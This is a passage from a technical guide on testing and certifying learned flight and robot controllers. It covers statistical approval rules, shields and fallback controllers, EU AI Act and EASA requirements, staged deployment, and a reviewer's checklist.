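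The search took 152 simulator runs per controller, only 18 per cent fewer than the 185 taken by an older method that also searches near the boundary. Weighting by the contract seems to have improved the decisions more than it reduced the number of runs, since removing it raised the share of unsafe approvals to 8.2 per cent. The 152 runs exclude the 250,000 needed to measure the 500 reference controllers at 500 conditions each.

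The proven limit is 10 per cent, and the 4.4 per cent is only a measurement. The limit applies to the share of *all* controllers that are both unsafe and approved. If the rule approved 50 of 100 controllers and 10 of those 50 were unsafe, it would respect the limit, although one in five approved controllers would be unsafe. The guarantee holds only if the new controller is comparable to the 500. A company that trains 50 controllers and submits the best one, or that switches to a new training method, breaks this assumption.

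The contract must also describe the real conditions. When the team changed the conditions by 30 per cent, unsafe approvals rose to 19.4 per cent, or 9.2 per cent with regular recalibration. Abstaining can also be unsafe, because robust MPC, the type of conventional controller used as the fallback, had a false-approval rate of 11.2 per cent when the team evaluated it on its own.

With a failure limit as loose as 5 per cent, a much simpler test would work. The tester could use the same 152 runs to try conditions drawn at random from the contract, and approve the controller if at most three runs fail. A controller whose true failure rate is above 5 per cent would then have at most a 5.1 per cent chance of approval, and one that fails 1 per cent of the time would have a 93 per cent chance. This test needs no reference controllers, and these probabilities apply to each controller separately. The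 team did not include it among the 14 alternatives they compared with their rule. Unlike the simple test, the boundary search maps where the controller begins to fail, which engineers need to know if the controller is rejected.

### After a failed test

The quickest response is to narrow the operating domain. If all the aircraft's failures happened in winds above 5 m/s, the engineers could lower the wind limit from 6 to 4 m/s and accept fewer flying days. Someone must then be able to tell when the wind exceeds the limit. The aircraft's controller does not observe the wind, so the operator would need to measure it at the airfield and have a plan for wind that picks up after take-off.

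The narrower claim also needs new evidence. If the engineers set the limit just below the weakest wind that caused a failure, the old runs under that limit contain no failures because of how they chose it. Using those runs as evidence would underestimate the failure rate.

Retraining is meant to remove the weakness itself. Senczyszyn (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process*, describes a controller that succeeded in every baseline test, in 90 per cent of tests with a new type of obstacle, and in 55 per cent of tests in heavy wind. After the team added wind to the training, success in wind rose to 95 per cent. One failure in 20 may still be too many, and a retrained network can get worse at something it used to do well, so the obstacle tests would also have to be run again.

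States in which an old controller failed are a poor test of a new one. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) searched for states from which simulated robots would fall. Only 13 per cent of the dangerous states they found for one Hopper controller were also dangerous for a second controller trained with a different algorithm. The second controller had other dangerous states, which a test based on the first one's failures would have missed. Engineers should keep old failures to check that repairs still work, and train new adversaries to find the new controller's failures.

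The final version needs a full search even if the last change was small, because a new input filter or a slower control loop changes the closed loop, just as new weights do. Teams will be tempted to skip the search after small changes because it takes a lot of time and computation.

### Shields and fallback controllers

The third response leaves the network alone and adds a *shield*, a component that checks each action and replaces dangerous ones. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a precise condition for letting an action through. Let $D$ be the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe, and let $F(s,a)$ be all the states that action $a$ might lead to from state $s$. The action is verified safe if

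$$F(s,a)\subseteq D$$

The fallback then always gets control while it can still cope. The method assumes that engineers already have such a fallback.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses the example of a train, for which the fallback can be full braking. Suppose the train is travelling at 40 m/s, can brake at 1 m/s² and must stop within 850 m. If it accelerates at 0.5 m/s² for one more second, it covers 40 m and then needs 820 m to stop, a total of 860 m. The shield therefore rejects the acceleration and brakes, and the train stops after 800 m.

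The mathematics behind that decision is certain, but it relies on an assumed braking rate. On wet rails that allow only 0.9 m/s², the train needs 889 m to stop and overruns. It also overruns if the position reading is wrong by more than 50 m. Testers should therefore attack the shield's assumptions as they do the network's readings.

Xiong and colleagues built an early shield for systems whose equations are unknown. They first attacked the controller, using Bayesian optimisation to search for small shifts in the system's actual state that led to a safety violation. They used the results to train a detector for dangerous states, then used reinforcement learning to train a second controller that brings the system back to states that the detector classifies as safe. The shield switches to this second controller whenever the detector raises an alarm.

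One test used a simulated F-16 fighter with a controller trained by PPO. Random shifts of the starting state caused a violation in 0.01 per cent of runs, while the attack managed 2.6 per cent. The shield stopped 96.4 per cent of the attacks on the original controller. The team then attacked the shielded system afresh and counted how many fewer unsafe states the search found. Some of their 20 controllers did much worse in this second test:

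| | Attacks on the original controller that the shield stopped | Reduction in unsafe states when the team attacked the shielded system |
|---|---|---|
| F-16, PPO | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Ant, DDPG | 94.3% | 93.6% |
| HalfCheetah, A2C | 91.4% | 34.5% |
| Hopper, PPO | 97.8% | 28.0% |
| Humanoid, PPO | 91.9% | 22.9% |

A team that ran only the first test on Hopper would have reported that the shield prevents 98 per cent of failures, but the fresh attack still found almost three-quarters as many unsafe states as before. The detector and the second controller are both learned, so they can have weaknesses of their own, and Xiong and colleagues state that their method gives no verifiable guarantee. The attacks moved the system itself and left its sensor readings correct, so the results don't show how the shield handles false readings.

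Engineers sometimes estimate the accident rate of an aircraft with a fallback controller by multiplying two failure rates. If the main controller fails on one flight in 1,000 and the fallback fails in one test in 100, the estimate is one accident in 100,000 flights. But if those tests began in calm, level flight, and the fallback fails in one of every five actual handovers, the actual rate is one accident in 5,000 flights.

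### What the rules require

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and developers may use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve this. Where appropriate, developers must also protect against inputs designed to make the system err. Article 9 requires them to test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance.

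Neither article specifies an attack, a perturbation budget or a number of adversaries. Article 55 of the Act explicitly requires adversarial testing from providers of the most capable general-purpose models, but the Act does not explicitly require it from providers of high-risk systems. A developer could therefore meet the wording of Article 15 by testing against a weak attack, unless a standard or an assessor requires more.

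These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in the supply of electricity or gas, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

Aircraft come under the Act only indirectly, through aviation law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as its response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not yet reinforcement learning, which EASA intends to add later. The terms of reference,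 EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on an earlier concept paper with the same limits on automation.

EASA (2026) published a draft of the next issue of that concept paper, which extends to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with the human user at a distance or absent, and took comments on it until 12 August. The paper is non-binding guidance on future rules. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the draft's opening chapters, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, so developers should define exactly the conditions it can handle and manage the remaining uncertainty. As of October 2026, then, a learned flight controller has to satisfy the general airworthiness rules, but EASA has no specific requirements for how it learned.

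EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a study with the aerospace company Collins, concludes that formal methods can help show that a network is stable and robust, but it does not recommend a particular method or tool.

The main functional safety standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It fits neural networks poorly, because a network can run exactly as its developers built it and still steer the vehicle into a wall. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. It requires developers to look for the conditions that trigger these hazards, including in scenarios nobody has thought of yet, and to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Adversarial search is an obvious way to look for these conditions, but the standard lets developers choose the method.

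### Releasing the controller in stages

Even a good safety case leaves doubts that only service can settle, so operators should extend the controller's authority gradually.

In *shadow running*, the learned controller receives live readings and calculates commands while the conventional controller steers the aircraft. Jang and colleagues recommend it, and according to mefby, EASA's draft allows it as a way to gather data. Shadow running can reveal sensor errors outside the claimed limits, missed computing deadlines and a monitor that raises too many false alarms. But it doesn't test the closed loop, because the learned controller's commands don't affect the aircraft's path.

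In limited operation, the controller runs the real plant only where a failure would do little harm. The fusion teams did this when they gave their networks control for short windows or near the end of a discharge. The aircraft could start over an empty field in light wind, with a pilot ready to take over. A person can also review the controller's commands before they reach the plant. Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching example, describes a trial in which a network with frozen weights recommends instructions and a human air traffic controller decides whether to issue them. A second network's estimate of future reward is shown as a live measure of confidence. Operators should treat that estimate with caution, because the second network learned from the same training runs and may be wrong in the same situations.

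During operation, the operator should record conditions as well as failures. If airspeed errors or winds exceed those assumed in the safety case, its evidence no longer applies, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Imrie and colleagues recommend logging whole sequences of states, because a single wrong action rarely explains a failure in a closed loop.

The operator should also decide before the first flight what would end the trial. Suppose the claim is that at most one flight in 1,000 leaves the 15 m band. A controller that just meets this claim has an 18 per cent chance of leaving the band at least once in its first 200 flights, but less than a 2 per cent chance of doing so twice. The operator should therefore investigate after one such flight and ground the controller after two. If the claim was that the controller *never* leaves the band under the conditions of that flight, one is enough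 to ground it. Even 200 flights without a failure show only that the rate is below about 1.5 per cent, so they cannot confirm the claim by themselves.

It has to remain practical to withdraw the learned controller, even after a year of good results. Unless the conventional controller is maintained and its operators stay in practice, there will be nothing safe to go back to.

### Questions for a reviewer

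A reviewer who receives a robustness report can start with these questions:

- Is the tested version the one that will run, with the same weights, filters and loop rate?
- What result would have refuted the claim?
- Where did each limit in the disturbance set come from: recordings, a data sheet or somebody else's paper?
- Did the team tune its attacks to this controller and its defences, and did the same attacks defeat a controller known to be weak?
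- How bad were the worst runs, in metres or degrees rather than in average return?
- Which distribution of conditions lies behind the failure rate, and how much does the rate change under another plausible one?
- Does the proof cover a single action or a whole run, and which equations does it rely on?
- How many scenarios that the controller passed in simulation did the team repeat on the real system?
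- What has changed since the last failed test, and which attacks did the team train again from scratch?
- Did the fallback tests start from the states in which the learned controller actually fails?
- Who chose the tests, and did the developers know them in advance?
- Who can withdraw the controller, on what evidence, and how quickly?
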